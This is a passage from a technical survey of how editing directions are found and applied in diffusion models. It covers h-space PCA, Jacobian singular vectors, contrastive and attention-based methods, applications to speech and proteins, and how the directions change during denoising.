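The improvement was uneven, however. The glasses direction's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as high as its effect on glasses, and the age direction still added or removed glasses nearly as much as before. Projection also weakened some intended edits. For example, the gender direction's effect on gender fell from 0.66 to 0.39.

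Haas and colleagues do not explain the rise for hats. They may have stretched the shortened vector back to its original length, which would magnify whatever remained and would also fit the stronger effect on glasses. Another possible cause is that the layers after the bottleneck are nonlinear, so directions that are perpendicular at the bottleneck need not have separate effects on the picture. The rise could also come from the measurement, because CLIP has learned its own associations between attributes.

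Projection can also remove too much, as the two-dimensional example shows. The mean difference for age includes some of the glasses factor. It is proportional to (1, 0.6), because older people wear glasses more often. Making the glasses direction (0.6, 1) perpendicular to it gives a multiple of (−0.6, 1), which adds glasses and makes the person younger. All the entries in the CLIP table are positive, so they are probably sizes without signs, and the remaining effect of 0.13 on age could be in either direction.

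Matching the examples avoids this. If the people with and without glasses have the same distribution of ages, the mean difference in the example is exactly the glasses direction, (0, 1). Matching can be difficult when a combination is rare. Wang and colleagues note that 97% of the blond people in the CelebA face data are female, so a direction for blond hair can also encode gender. Blond men make up 1% of the training data. By adding separate directions for gender and hair, Wang and colleagues produced blond men with 68.4% accuracy and blond women with 80.1%.

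### Learning directions without labels

PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, but a useful edit might correspond to a direction in which they vary little. Later methods look for directions whose effects on the output are easy to tell apart.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, train two networks while keeping the denoiser frozen. A shift network holds K candidate directions. In each training iteration, it applies one of them at a random strength, and the denoiser generates two images from the same starting noise, one with the shift and one without. A second network, the reconstructor, uses the two images to predict which direction was applied and how strongly. Training both networks together favours directions with distinct visible effects.

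The networks can satisfy the training objective trivially by turning every image into a fixed pattern that identifies the direction. This happened on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, when the only safeguard was a penalty on changes to the pixels. Zhang and colleagues fixed it by adding a discriminator, a third network trained to distinguish shifted images from unshifted ones, and training the shift network to produce images that the discriminator classifies as unshifted. Image quality then stayed close to that of the original model.

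They measured how often the reconstructor identified the direction and how often people found the direction interpretable. Sixteen assessors with experience in computer vision scored a direction 1 if its effect was smooth, consistent across eight examples and easy to interpret, and 0 otherwise.

| Dataset | Candidate directions | Reconstructor accuracy | Mean human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
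| MNIST | 32 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | 256 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| AFHQ dogs | 256 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The reconstructor did best on CelebA-HQ, where people found the smallest share of directions interpretable, so directions that can be told apart evidently need not be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues deliberately set K higher than the likely number of separate attributes, so some directions had to mix attributes, such as one that changed both the thickness and the width of a digit. Their examples show only the directions that are approximately disentangled. Even so, a score of 0.28 with 256 directions corresponds to about 70 usable ones, far more than the handful that Haas and colleagues illustrate from PCA.

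Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, search for directions in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using about 100 unlabelled images of one kind of subject. Their directions are not in h-space. Each is a learned vector d_k that goes into the denoiser in place of the text embedding, and its effect on image a is the resulting change in predicted noise:

Δε_k^a = ε_θ(x_t^a, d_k) − ε_θ(x_t^a, ∅)

where ∅ stands for an empty prompt. The loss for direction j is contrastive, meaning that it pulls some pairs together and pushes others apart:

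L = −log [ Σ exp(sim(Δε_j^a, Δε_j^b)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(Δε_j^a, Δε_i^a)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant set to 0.5. The upper sum covers pairs of different images a and b, and is large if direction j affects them in similar ways. The lower sum covers the other directions i applied to the same image, and is small if their effects differ from that of j. Dalva and Yanardag edit an image by adding a multiple of Δε to the predicted noise during part of the sampling process.

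Learning 100 directions for faces took about seven hours on one graphics card. The directions changed attributes ranging from age and race to lipstick and moustaches. Learning from 10 images gave coarser edits, and 1,000 images gave no clear advantage over 100. Learning 10 directions instead of 100 also gave broader and slightly more entangled edits, possibly because each direction has to be more specific when it must differ from 99 others.

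To check for entanglement, Dalva and Yanardag measured how each of five directions changed CLIP's classification of the others' attributes. The direction they named "Child" raised the score for "child" by 32.8 points but had a larger effect on the score for "Indian", which it lowered by 37.7. It also raised the score for "lipstick" by 11.7 points, slightly more than the lipstick direction did. Dalva and Yanardag attribute the effect on race to biases in Stable Diffusion. The contrastive loss cannot prevent such mixtures, because a direction that always both makes people younger and changes their apparent race is as consistent across images as one that only makes them younger.

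In a survey of 50 people, NoiseCLR scored 3.05 out of 5 for disentanglement, compared with 2.73 for the best of four other diffusion methods. Its score for edit quality was also the highest, at 2.65.

### Directions from the attention weights

*Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing* (Anand, Vali and colleagues, 2025) computes directions from the denoiser's weights alone, without generating any images. It uses a self-attention layer in the downward half of the U-Net. The layer multiplies the features at each grid point by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares queries with keys to determine how much each point takes from the values at the others.

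They ask which small change to the features would alter the layer's output most. Under some simplifying assumptions, the answer is the leading eigenvector of

C = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

that is, the direction that the three matrices together stretch most. Further eigenvectors give more directions. They add one to the features between 80% and 50% of the noising range, when the sample is still very noisy.

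The main assumption is that features in this range are approximately white, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variance. The noise in x_t is white, but features that have passed through several trained layers need not be. PCA on white features would find no preferred directions, whereas PCA at the bottleneck finds clear ones. The bottleneck is a different layer, so this result doesn't contradict the assumption, but it makes the assumption hard to accept without measurement. The derivation also replaces SᵀS with the identity, where S is the matrix of attention weights. This is exact only if every grid point attends to a single point and no two attend to the same one.

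The edits may be good even if the derivation is weak. On CelebA-HQ, Anand and colleagues tested 15 directions on 100 images and compared their method with four others, including Asyrp and NoiseCLR. Their method scored highest on identity preservation (0.82, against 0.68 to 0.78) and on CLIP-measured match to the intended change (0.75, against 0.58 to 0.65). An edit took 3 seconds, against 79 for the next fastest method, a reduction of about 96%, although the abstract gives 60%. They did not compare the eigenvectors with random directions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on the decomposition.

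### Speech

Varshavsky-Hassid, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of h-space outside images in *On the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion-Based Text-to-Speech Models*. They studied Grad-TTS, which takes a text and a vector identifying the speaker and uses a U-Net to produce a spectrogram in ten denoising steps. Another network turns the spectrogram into sound. The size of the bottleneck activations depends on the text's length, so they computed directions separately for each of 50 texts, using 247 speakers.

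The first principal component had a correlation of 0.9 with the speaker's gender. The second had a correlation of 0.6 with loudness and with the harmonics-to-noise ratio, a measure of how clear a voice is. Random projections correlated with none of the attributes. These correlations are averages over all timesteps and texts. The one for gender hardly varied, so here the first component represents the same attribute throughout. But the researchers used absolute values, which would hide any changes of sign.

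Moving along the first component changed voices smoothly between male and female. Listeners heard the intended gender in 88% of the edited samples, compared with 82% for unedited speech, and rated the two about equally natural (3.86 and 3.95 out of 5). Moving along the second component did not change the perceived gender.

The mean difference between male and female speakers gave a stronger edit, with 94% accuracy, but naturalness fell to 3.59. Applying the same arithmetic to the model's input speaker vector did worse on both measures, at 76% and 3.19. This suggests that the bottleneck represents gender more linearly than the input does.

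Varshavsky-Hassid and colleagues tested one English model trained on audiobooks, and gender was the only labelled attribute. The set-up also favours a clear result. With the text fixed, samples differ mainly in speaker, much as aligned faces differ mainly in their features. Grad-TTS also receives the speaker's identity as an input, so the first component may simply reflect that input. In the face models, by contrast, the denoiser receives information about gender only through the noisy image.

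*Zero-Shot Unsupervised and Text-Based Audio Editing Using DDPM Inversion* (2024) repeats the random-direction test on audio, using a different kind of principal component. As with faces, random changes of the same size as the principal-component edits were barely perceptible, and larger ones degraded the sound.

### Cells, molecules and proteins

Work on medical and molecular data mostly uses other latent spaces. *DiffEx* (2025) looks for subtle differences between microscope images of cells. It trains an encoder, uses a contrastive method to find directions in the encoder's latent space, and shifts images along them towards the opposite class of a classifier. Because the encoder is newly trained, the results do not show whether an existing denoiser has similar directions.

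Linear directions are also common in models of small molecules. *Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows* (2024) describes an earlier method, ChemSpace, that finds directions for molecular properties from flat boundaries, as Shen and colleagues did with faces. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) handles correlated attributes more carefully. It fits linear predictors of chemical properties to the latent codes of a variational autoencoder, which is not a diffusion model. It accepts a direction only if the prediction still holds after controlling for features of the text notation that represents the molecule, and if the property changes in the decoded molecules as well as in the predictor's output. Five properties, including polar surface area, met both conditions and changed steadily along their directions.

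The most informative molecular test involves Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A large network called the trunk processes the amino acid sequence, and a diffusion module then generates the atom positions. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for helices, strands and irregular coils, the three standard types of local structure. They trained linear classifiers on the trunk's activations for 389 proteins and added the resulting directions to the trunk's output for 97 others. The edits thus changed the diffusion module's input rather than its internal activations. Even control edits to those activations damaged the structure.

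At the main strength tested, the helix direction increased the share of the protein in helices by 3.9 percentage points more than a random direction of equal size did. The coil direction increased the share in coils by 6.1 points. The strand direction barely changed the share in strands (−0.1 points) and instead turned helices into coils, even though its classifier was right 93% of the time when it predicted a strand. Adding strand directions at 12 earlier layers did not work either.

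Jedryszek and colleagues suggest that the architecture explains this. A strand forms by pairing with another strand, and the trunk stores information about pairs in a separate set of activations. Information flows from those activations to the ones they edited, but not back. Other researchers had already made Boltz-1 produce hairpins, which consist of two paired strands, by editing the pair activations.

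## Directions for a single image from the denoiser's Jacobian

The methods in the previous section average over many images, which favours large and common changes. Haas and colleagues, for example, found no principal component that closed the eyes. To find smaller changes, several groups analyse the denoiser at a single image. They approximate the network near that image by a linear map and take the directions that change the map's output most. This requires no labels or training.

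### Four choices of map

Let f be some part of the denoiser's computation, z its input and J its Jacobian at z. For a small step v,

f(z + v) ≈ f(z) + J·v

The directions of interest are the top right singular vectors of J, the input directions that change the output most.

Researchers have used at least four pairs of input and output. Haas and colleagues study how the bottleneck activations affect the predicted noise. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, study how the noisy image affects the bottleneck activations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, study how the noisy image directly affects the predicted clean image. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, start from the text embedding, and their directions apply to a concept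 such as "dog" rather than to a single image.

| Work | Input | Output | Where the edit goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haas and colleagues | Bottleneck activations h_t | Predicted noise | Bottleneck, at every timestep |
| Park and colleagues | Noisy image x_t | Bottleneck activations h_t | Noisy image, at one timestep |
| Chen and colleagues | Noisy image x_t | Predicted clean image P_t | Noisy image, at one timestep |
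| Skierś and colleagues | Text embedding | Predicted clean image P_t | Embedding of one word |

The choice of output determines what a large singular value means. In Park and colleagues' method, a large value means that the bottleneck activations change a lot, but the picture may not. The predicted clean image is closer to what a viewer sees, but at high noise levels it is a blurred average of the possible images.

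### The pullback metric

Park and colleagues wanted a way to measure steps between noisy images. Ordinary distance is a poor choice because most of what it measures is noise. Kwon and colleagues had found that h-space behaves roughly linearly, so Park and colleagues use ordinary distance there and define the length of a step in x_t as the length of the change it causes in h_t:

‖v‖² = (J·v)ᵀ(J·v) = vᵀJᵀJ v

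This is called the pullback metric because it carries a measure of length from the output back to the input. Suppose that J is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.5. The step (1, 0) then has a length of 3, and the step (0, 1) has a length of 0.5. The diagonal step (1, 1)/√2, whose ordinary length is 1, has a squared length of (9 + 0.25)/2 = 4.625 and so a length of about 2.15. Changing the output by 1 takes a move of 1/3 of a unit along the first coordinate or 2 units along the second.

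The right singular vectors of J are the unit steps that are longest under this metric, so using the metric to find directions gives the same result as the singular value decomposition. The metric is more useful for computing distances and shortest paths.

The metric also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying a bottleneck channel by 10 and dividing it by 10 before the next layer would leave every image unchanged, but steps that affect this channel would become longer, and the ranking of the singular vectors could change. Methods that measure changes in the predicted image avoid this problem.

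### Power iteration

For a 256 × 256 colour image and a bottleneck of 32,768 numbers, J has about 6.4 billion entries and would take up 26 gigabytes. The Jacobian of the predicted clean image would be six times as large. Power iteration finds the top singular vectors without storing either. Haas and colleagues describe a version that needs only two kinds of product:

1. Start with a random vector v.
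2. Compute u = J·v. This is the derivative of f(z + a·v) with respect to the single number a, at a = 0.
3. Compute Jᵀ·u. This is the gradient, with respect to z, of the dot product of f(z) and u, with u held constant.
4. Rescale the result to length 1, call it v, and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ, which stretches the top singular vector more than the others. In the example above, JᵀJ has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal. Starting from (1, 1), one round gives (9, 0.25) and two give (81, 0.0625), before rescaling, so the second coordinate is then 1,296 times smaller than the first. Convergence is much slower if the top two singular values are close. If they are 3 and 2.9, it takes about 34 rounds to shrink the second coordinate tenfold relative to the first.

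To find several singular vectors, one runs the procedure on a batch of vectors and makes them perpendicular again after every round, since otherwise they would all converge to the first singular vector. Park and colleagues use the same algorithm with 10 to 100 rounds. Finding 50 directions for one image took three to four minutes on one graphics card, and finding three took about ten seconds.

If the input and output have the same size and J is nearly symmetric, repeated multiplication by J alone finds the same directions with less computation. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, approximate J·v by running the denoiser at x_t and at x_t + δ·v and dividing the difference between the outputs by δ. Their method needs only forward passes, and they apply it to diffusion transformers, which have no bottleneck.

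### Local changes at the bottleneck

Haas and colleagues found that, on faces, the top singular vectors opened and closed the eyes, moved the mouth and raised the eyebrows. They computed each direction at one timestep and applied it at all timesteps. Every timestep gives a different set of directions, so finding three at each of 50 steps would give 150 candidates to inspect.

Each direction comes from one face, but adding it to other faces at the same strength had similar effects. The evidence for this consists of example pictures. Directions for churches and bedrooms were harder to interpret than those for faces, as they were with PCA.

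Haas and colleagues can also restrict the search to part of the image by multiplying the predicted noise by a mask before taking the Jacobian. The mask is 1 inside a chosen region, such as the mouth, and 0 outside. The top singular vectors are then the directions that change that region most. The calculation doesn't penalise changes elsewhere, so a direction that altered both the mouth and the background could still rank highly.

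### Editing the noisy image

Park and colleagues apply their edit to x_t, once, at a single timestep:

1. Run DDIM inversion on the photograph to obtain x_T.
2. Denoise x_T as usual down to the chosen step t.
3. Compute the top singular vectors of the map from x_t to h_t.
4. Choose one of them, v, and move x_t using the formula below.
5. Continue denoising from the changed sample to obtain the edited image.

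Adding a multiple of v directly sometimes gave noisy images. Instead, they use a formula that they call x-space guidance, where γ sets the strength:

x̃_t = x_t + γ · [ε_θ(x_t + v, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)]

The edits looked similar to those from direct addition but had fewer artefacts, especially in Stable Diffusion. Park and colleagues say they do not know why. The formula for the predicted clean image makes the result more puzzling, because it allows one to rewrite the bracket as

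(v − √α_t · [P_t(x_t + v) − P_t(x_t)]) / √(1 − α_t)

The second term in the numerator is the part of v that the denoiser treats as image content. Subtracting it leaves the part that the denoiser treats as noise, which might seem useless for editing. At very high noise levels, P_t hardly responds to v and √α_t is tiny, so the guidance is almost the same as direct addition. This agrees with Park and colleagues' observation that the two methods differ more at 0.6T than at T.

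The directions changed attributes such as age, gender, species and texture. Edits at T made coarse changes, while those at 0.6T affected details such as facial expression. Random directions severely distorted the images, but when Park and colleagues projected a random vector onto the space spanned by their singular vectors, it produced meaningful changes, such as a new pose, without distortion. This test is close to the harder baseline that the PCA experiments lacked. The result supports the claim that the subspace is meaningful, but suggests that the individual singular vectors are not special, since random mixtures of them work too.

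In Stable Diffusion, the Jacobian also depends on the prompt. Park and colleagues used a prompt only to compute the directions, and ran the inversion and sampling without one. With the prompt "lion", the top three directions all gave the animal in the photograph lion-like features. The top directions for "zebra" had nearly identical effects, whereas those for "chimpanzee" had different effects. Directions computed with a prompt therefore move the image towards the text more than they isolate separate factors of the image.

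### Moving a direction to another image

Each image has its own singular vectors, so giving curly hair to the people in ten images would require finding the right direction ten times. Park and colleagues try to avoid this by finding the direction once and transferring it to the other images. They convert the first image's direction v into the corresponding change in the bottleneck, u, project u onto the space spanned by the second image's top bottleneck directions, and convert the result back into a step for the second noisy image.

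Park and colleagues call this parallel transport, a term from geometry for carrying a vector along a curved surface while turning it as little as possible. Parallel transport normally involves many small moves along a path, with a projection at each, but they assume that h-space is flat and use a single projection. For example, if u is (1, 0, 0) and the second image's directions span the plane containing (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the projection is (0.64, 0.48, 0), which keeps 80% of the length of u and turns it by about 37 degrees.

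The transferred directions had consistent effects at T but worked poorly at 0.6T, where the spaces for different images have less in common. So the method transfers coarse edits better than the fine ones that might most need an image-specific direction.

### Where the edits fail

One of Park and colleagues' directions added a beard to a woman's face and also turned her into a man. They attribute this to the training data, in which women rarely have beards. They suggest that decomposing the Jacobian separates attributes to some extent, but the singular vectors it produces must be perpendicular, and the directions for changes a person would name may not be.

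Some directions in Stable Diffusion changed the image abruptly rather than gradually as the edit strength increased. Edits at timestep T were especially unstable, except in landscapes with no main object. This is a problem in practice because large changes have to be made early in denoising.

Edits that used prompts sometimes failed in other ways. Asking for a pose or action sometimes changed the subject's identity, and some edits altered the background. Changing one animal into another with a very different shape, such as a giraffe into a tiger, often worked badly. Park and colleagues suggest this is because the directions come from features already in the noisy image, which limits how far the result can differ from it.

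### From the noisy image to the predicted clean image

Chen and colleagues' method, LOCO Edit, relies on two properties of the map from x_t to P_t. The first is that its Jacobian has low rank, so a few singular vectors account for nearly all of the response. They measured rank as the number of singular values needed to make up 98% of the sum of squares. Between 0.2T and 0.7T, the rank was below 10% of the number of dimensions in both U-Nets and transformers, or fewer than about 307 out of 3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour image. The rank was close to full near pure noise and near the clean image.

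Second, the map is nearly linear over quite large steps. At about 0.7T, the linear approximation remained accurate for a step of length 40, which is substantial given that the noise in a 32 × 32 colour image has a typical length of about 55. The approximation was much worse near the clean image.

These properties allow LOCO Edit to change one region in a single step while actively protecting the others. Chen and colleagues invert a photograph to between 0.5T and 0.7T and select a region with a mask. They compute the top five singular vectors for the predicted image inside the mask, choose one, v, and compute another five for the area outside. If the columns of V̄ are the outside directions, the edit is

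v_p = (I − V̄V̄ᵀ) · v

rescaled to length 1. They add a multiple of v_p to x_t and finish denoising. This is the same kind of projection that Haas and colleagues used to remove unwanted attributes, but it requires no labels, because the mask specifies what should stay the same.

To see what the projection adds to a mask, suppose the input has two numbers, a and b. A mouth pixel equals 2a + b and a background pixel equals b. The unit step that changes the mouth most is about (0.89, 0.45), which changes the mouth by 2.24 but the background by 0.45. The background changes only along (0, 1). Removing that component from the step and rescaling to unit length gives (1, 0), which changes the mouth by 2 and leaves the background unchanged.

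Human evaluators judged whether each edit changed the target and left unrelated regions alone. They also judged the same directions on other images.

| Method | Successful local edits | Successful transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOCO Edit | 80% | 91% |
| Blended Diffusion | 55% | Not possible |
| Asyrp | 47% | 58% |
| Directions from the predicted noise | 37% | 24% |
| NoiseCLR | 32% | 66% |
| Park and colleagues' method | 32% | 14% |

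This comparison favours a method that uses a mask. Asyrp, NoiseCLR and the method of Park and colleagues were not designed for local edits, and the table leaves out the closest alternative, the masked method of Haas and colleagues. Blended Diffusion, which uses a mask, kept the images closer to the originals but sometimes failed to make the requested change.

The transfer result is more surprising because Chen and colleagues add the same vector to another noisy image without projecting it onto that image's directions. The vectors look like the features they change, so a direction for the eyes has the shape of eyes at a particular place in the image. Transfer worked despite moderate differences in shape and position, but adding a direction to an image without the relevant feature had almost no effect. The datasets mostly have centred subjects, which probably makes transfer much easier.

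Chen and colleagues rejected editing the bottleneck partly because the predicted image responded much less to changes in h_t than to changes in x_t. This comparison depends on the units of the activations and considers only one timestep. Haas and colleagues obtained clear edits by changing the bottleneck throughout sampling, so a small response at one timestep does not rule out editing there.

### How the clean-image and score Jacobians are related

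Some studies take the largest singular values of the denoiser's Jacobian, while others take the smallest singular values of the score's Jacobian. Under certain conditions these identify the same directions. Write s for the score and rearrange Tweedie's formula:

√α_t · P_t = x_t + (1 − α_t) · s

Differentiating both sides with respect to x_t gives

√α_t · J_P = I + (1 − α_t) · J_s

where J_P and J_s are the Jacobians of the predicted clean image and the score. If J_P multiplies a direction by μ, then J_s multiplies it by

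−(1 − √α_t · μ) / (1 − α_t)

When √α_t · μ is between 0 and 1, a larger μ makes this number smaller in size, so the ranking reverses.

In a dataset of two-pixel images where the first pixel follows a standard normal distribution and the second is always zero, the data manifold is a straight line. With α_t at 0.9, the ideal denoiser multiplies the first pixel by 0.95 and sets the second to zero, so J_P has singular values of 0.95 along the line and 0 across it. The formula gives singular values for J_s of 1 along the line and 10 across it. A step along the line leads to another plausible image, so the denoiser's prediction moves with it. The denoiser removes a step off the line as noise, and the score changes sharply to point back towards the data.

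Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, use the Jacobian of the score, J_s, instead of the denoiser's. They define the tangent directions as the right singular vectors of J_s with small singular values, and the normal directions as those with large ones.

The relation also explains why the choice between predicted noise and predicted image matters in some methods but not in others. Haas and colleagues hold x_t constant and vary h_t, so the term I disappears and the two Jacobians differ only by a constant factor, which leaves them with the same singular vectors in the same order. When x_t varies, the order is reversed for the predicted noise, which is a multiple of the score, so its top directions should be mostly noise. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, directions from the predicted noise did much worse than LOCO Edit, as expected, but slightly better than those of Park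 and colleagues, which the relation does not explain.

For an ideal denoiser, there is a further identity, which Graikos and colleagues use in a slightly different notation:

J_P = √α_t / (1 − α_t) · Cov(x_0 | x_t)

The covariance describes how the clean images compatible with x_t differ from one another, so the top singular vectors of J_P are the principal components of those images. The audio-editing study mentioned in the previous section uses principal components of this kind.

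The reversal fails between separate groups of images. In the opening section's dataset of two one-pixel images, −1 and +1, a noisy value of 0 is halfway between them. With α_t at 0.9, J_P is about 9.5 and J_s is 80, so both are large. A small step determines which of the two images the denoiser predicts, because there is no continuous set of images to move along. Crossing a gap between groups could produce abrupt changes like those in Stable Diffusion, although Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

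Curvature also affects the singular values. *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) explains that on a flat manifold, the Jacobian can act as a projection that preserves all tangent directions equally. But if the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the noisy sample is 2 units from the centre, moving the sample a small step sideways moves the nearest point on the circle only half as far. Two equally meaningful directions can therefore have different singular values because the manifold bends more along one of them. The data's density along the manifold and errors in the denoiser also change the values, so the ranking of directions by singular value is less reliable than the subspace they span.

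Tangent and normal directions separate most clearly when there is little noise. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) derives a bound for an ideal denoiser on curved manifolds, in which the response along the manifold is about 1/√α_t and the response across it shrinks in proportion to the noise variance. At edges and corners of the data's support, however, *Boundary-layer asymptotics for Gaussian-smoothed singular measures* (2026) finds additional singular directions inside the support, so a simple division into tangent and normal no longer describes the denoiser.

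Trained denoisers meet these conditions only approximately. Unlike a covariance matrix, a network's Jacobian need not be symmetric. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found the Jacobian nearly symmetric below 0.1T and between 0.6T and 0.7T. Saito and Matsubara argue that small and large singular values are still approximately separated at the intermediate noise levels they use, although the gap there is only moderate.

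The singular values can also differ between models with indistinguishable denoising errors. Graikos and colleagues compared three such diffusion transformers on noisy versions of 100 ImageNet photographs. The models that generated better images had larger top eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle parts of sampling. Steps along the top directions changed the smallest model's predictions less, and less meaningfully, than those of the larger models. Three models is a small sample, but the researchers also found that training models to respond more strongly along the top directions improved generation on ImageNet.

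### Directions in the text embedding

The singular vectors for a face without glasses may not include one that adds glasses. In such cases, Chen and colleagues compute the predicted clean image with and without an editing prompt and call the difference d. They use Jᵀ·d as the direction, with J computed under the editing prompt. This is the change to the noisy image that moves the prediction towards d fastest. They still apply the mask and remove the directions that affect other regions.

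Skierś and colleagues apply the same operation to the text embedding, with differences between generated images in place of differences between prompts. They generate 10,000 pictures of one concept, such as "dog", from the same prompt. They then add noise to one picture, predict the clean image, and measure the squared difference between this prediction and a second picture. If z is the second picture's compressed code and c the embedding, the gradient is

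g = 2Jᵀ · (P_t − z)

where J is the Jacobian of P_t with respect to c. Moving c against this gradient makes the prediction more like the second picture. Differences that the embedding cannot control contribute nothing, because Jᵀ maps them to zero.

They repeat this for 10,000 pairs, using only the part of the gradient for the word that names the concept. Then they decompose the gradients with PCA or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each gradient as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. PCA would roughly recover the top eigenvectors of the average JᵀJ, an average pullback metric, if the differences between pictures pointed equally in all directions. Because they don't, PCA's ranking of directions also reflects how the generated pictures vary.

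To test this where the answer is known, Skierś and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on images of single shapes. Squares varied in three colour values, triangles also varied in size, and circles varied in position as well. They compared the space their method found with the directions in the embedding that controlled these attributes.

| Shape | True dimensions | Estimated dimensions | Share of true space recovered | Share of recovered space that is true |
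| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

The two extra dimensions for the circle were properties of the trained model. Steps along them changed its images six to nine times as much as random steps of the same size, although nothing in the dataset corresponded to the extra dimensions. A Jacobian describes what the network responds to, including anything it has learned imperfectly.

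The true factors are unknown in Stable Diffusion XL and its faster, distilled version, so tests on these models are less direct. Across five concepts, the discovered directions changed images about three times as much as random directions of the same length, according to a learned measure of visual difference. Combining three discovered directions chosen at random also restored some of the variety that distillation had removed. With the sparse autoencoder, the Fréchet Inception Distance from the original model's images fell from 86.9 to 38.9 for pictures of a person, but only from 104.0 to 99.6 for monsters. With PCA, the distance for monsters rose to 107.5.

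The method also found recognisable directions in Flux Schnell, a diffusion transformer, including one that made a dog lie down. But some directions had almost no visible effect and others produced chaotic textures. Strong edits to one word could also change other subjects in the picture, because the embedding of each word depends on the rest of the prompt.

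## How the directions change as the noise is removed

The singular vectors in the previous section describe the denoiser at one noisy image and one step. Park and colleagues also measured how these directions change during denoising and from one image to another. Their measurements indicate when a direction found for one image or step is likely to work for another.

### Comparing two sets of directions

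At each point, Park and colleagues kept the top 50 directions in the bottleneck and called the space they span the local tangent space. They compared two such spaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one space and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The distance between the spaces is

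D = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₅₀²)

If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two spaces, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of these angles. For example, the plane containing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) shares a line with the plane containing (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the first angle is 0. The second is about 37 degrees, or 0.64 radians, so D is 0.64. For two 50-dimensional spaces at right angles, D is 11.1. For two random 50-dimensional spaces in a bottleneck of 32,768 numbers, D would be about 10.9.

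Park and colleagues compared the spaces in the bottleneck because the pullback metric differs from one noisy image to the next, so it gives no common way to measure angles between their directions. As a check, they moved directions between spaces by parallel transport and found that the directions turned more when the spaces were further apart. One weakness of the distance D is that it gives all 50 directions equal weight, so two spaces could share the few directions that anyone would use for editing and still be far apart.

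### What changes along the trajectory

Each direction in the noisy image is a pattern the same size as the image. Near the start of denoising (timestep T), these patterns vary mostly at low frequencies, which appear as broad patches of light and dark. At later steps, more of the variation is at high frequencies, which appear as edges and texture. A pattern computed at T is therefore poorly suited to fine edits at later steps.

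Park and colleagues averaged D over pairs drawn from 15 samples at each step. The tangent spaces of different images were most alike at T and became less alike as denoising proceeded. This fits their finding that directions transferred from one image to another worked at T but worked poorly at 0.6T.

Within a single model, tangent spaces differed more between distant steps than between neighbouring ones. These differences were smaller in a model trained on CelebA-HQ faces than in one trained on ImageNet. This may explain why Haas and colleagues, who worked mainly with aligned faces, could compute a direction at one timestep and apply it at all of them. Doing this is riskier with a model trained on varied photographs.

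**Differences between prompts.** Park and colleagues computed tangent spaces for Stable Diffusion using 50 photo captions from the MS-COCO dataset. Captions with similar CLIP vectors gave similar spaces, most strongly early in sampling. The spaces for different captions stayed far apart until about 0.7T and then moved closer together. A direction computed with one prompt is therefore easier to reuse with another at late steps, but by then it can mostly change only details.

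### Why broad features settle first

The dataset of two one-pixel images, −1 and +1, helps to explain these trends. Dividing the noisy sample by √α_t gives x = x_0 + σn, where σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. If the two images are equally common, the probability that x came from +1 is

P(+1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/σ²))

At x = 1, this is 0.62 when σ = 2 and 0.9997 when σ = 0.5. For the same noisy value, the outcome is very uncertain at the higher noise level and almost certain at the lower one.

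Broad features become clear earlier in denoising because many pixels provide evidence about them. Suppose a sky covers 16 pixels, all +1 (bright) or all −1 (dark), while an earring covers one pixel, which is also +1 or −1. If every noisy pixel has the value 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 2, the probability of a bright sky is 0.9997, but the probability of a bright earring is only 0.62.

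The covariance identity from the previous section implies that an ideal denoiser's top directions are the principal components of the images compatible with x_t. Near T, almost every image in the dataset is compatible with x_t, so the directions are close to the principal components of the whole dataset for any starting sample. For photographs, these are mostly broad patterns. As the noise falls, the directions become specific to the sample because the compatible images do.

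A prompt also narrows the set of compatible images. It does most of the narrowing early in denoising, but later the noisy image already rules out nearly everything the prompt would. This would explain why tangent spaces for different images move apart while those for different prompts come together. However, the identity concerns the predicted image, and Park and colleagues took their measurements at the bottleneck, so it explains their results only by analogy.

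### When one peak becomes two

In the two-image example, the density of noisy samples has a single peak at 0 when the noise is strong and two peaks when it is weak. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) compared this change to spontaneous symmetry breaking in physics, where a system governed by symmetric laws ends up in one of several equivalent states. For instance, a magnet becomes magnetised in a particular direction as it cools, although the laws favour no direction.

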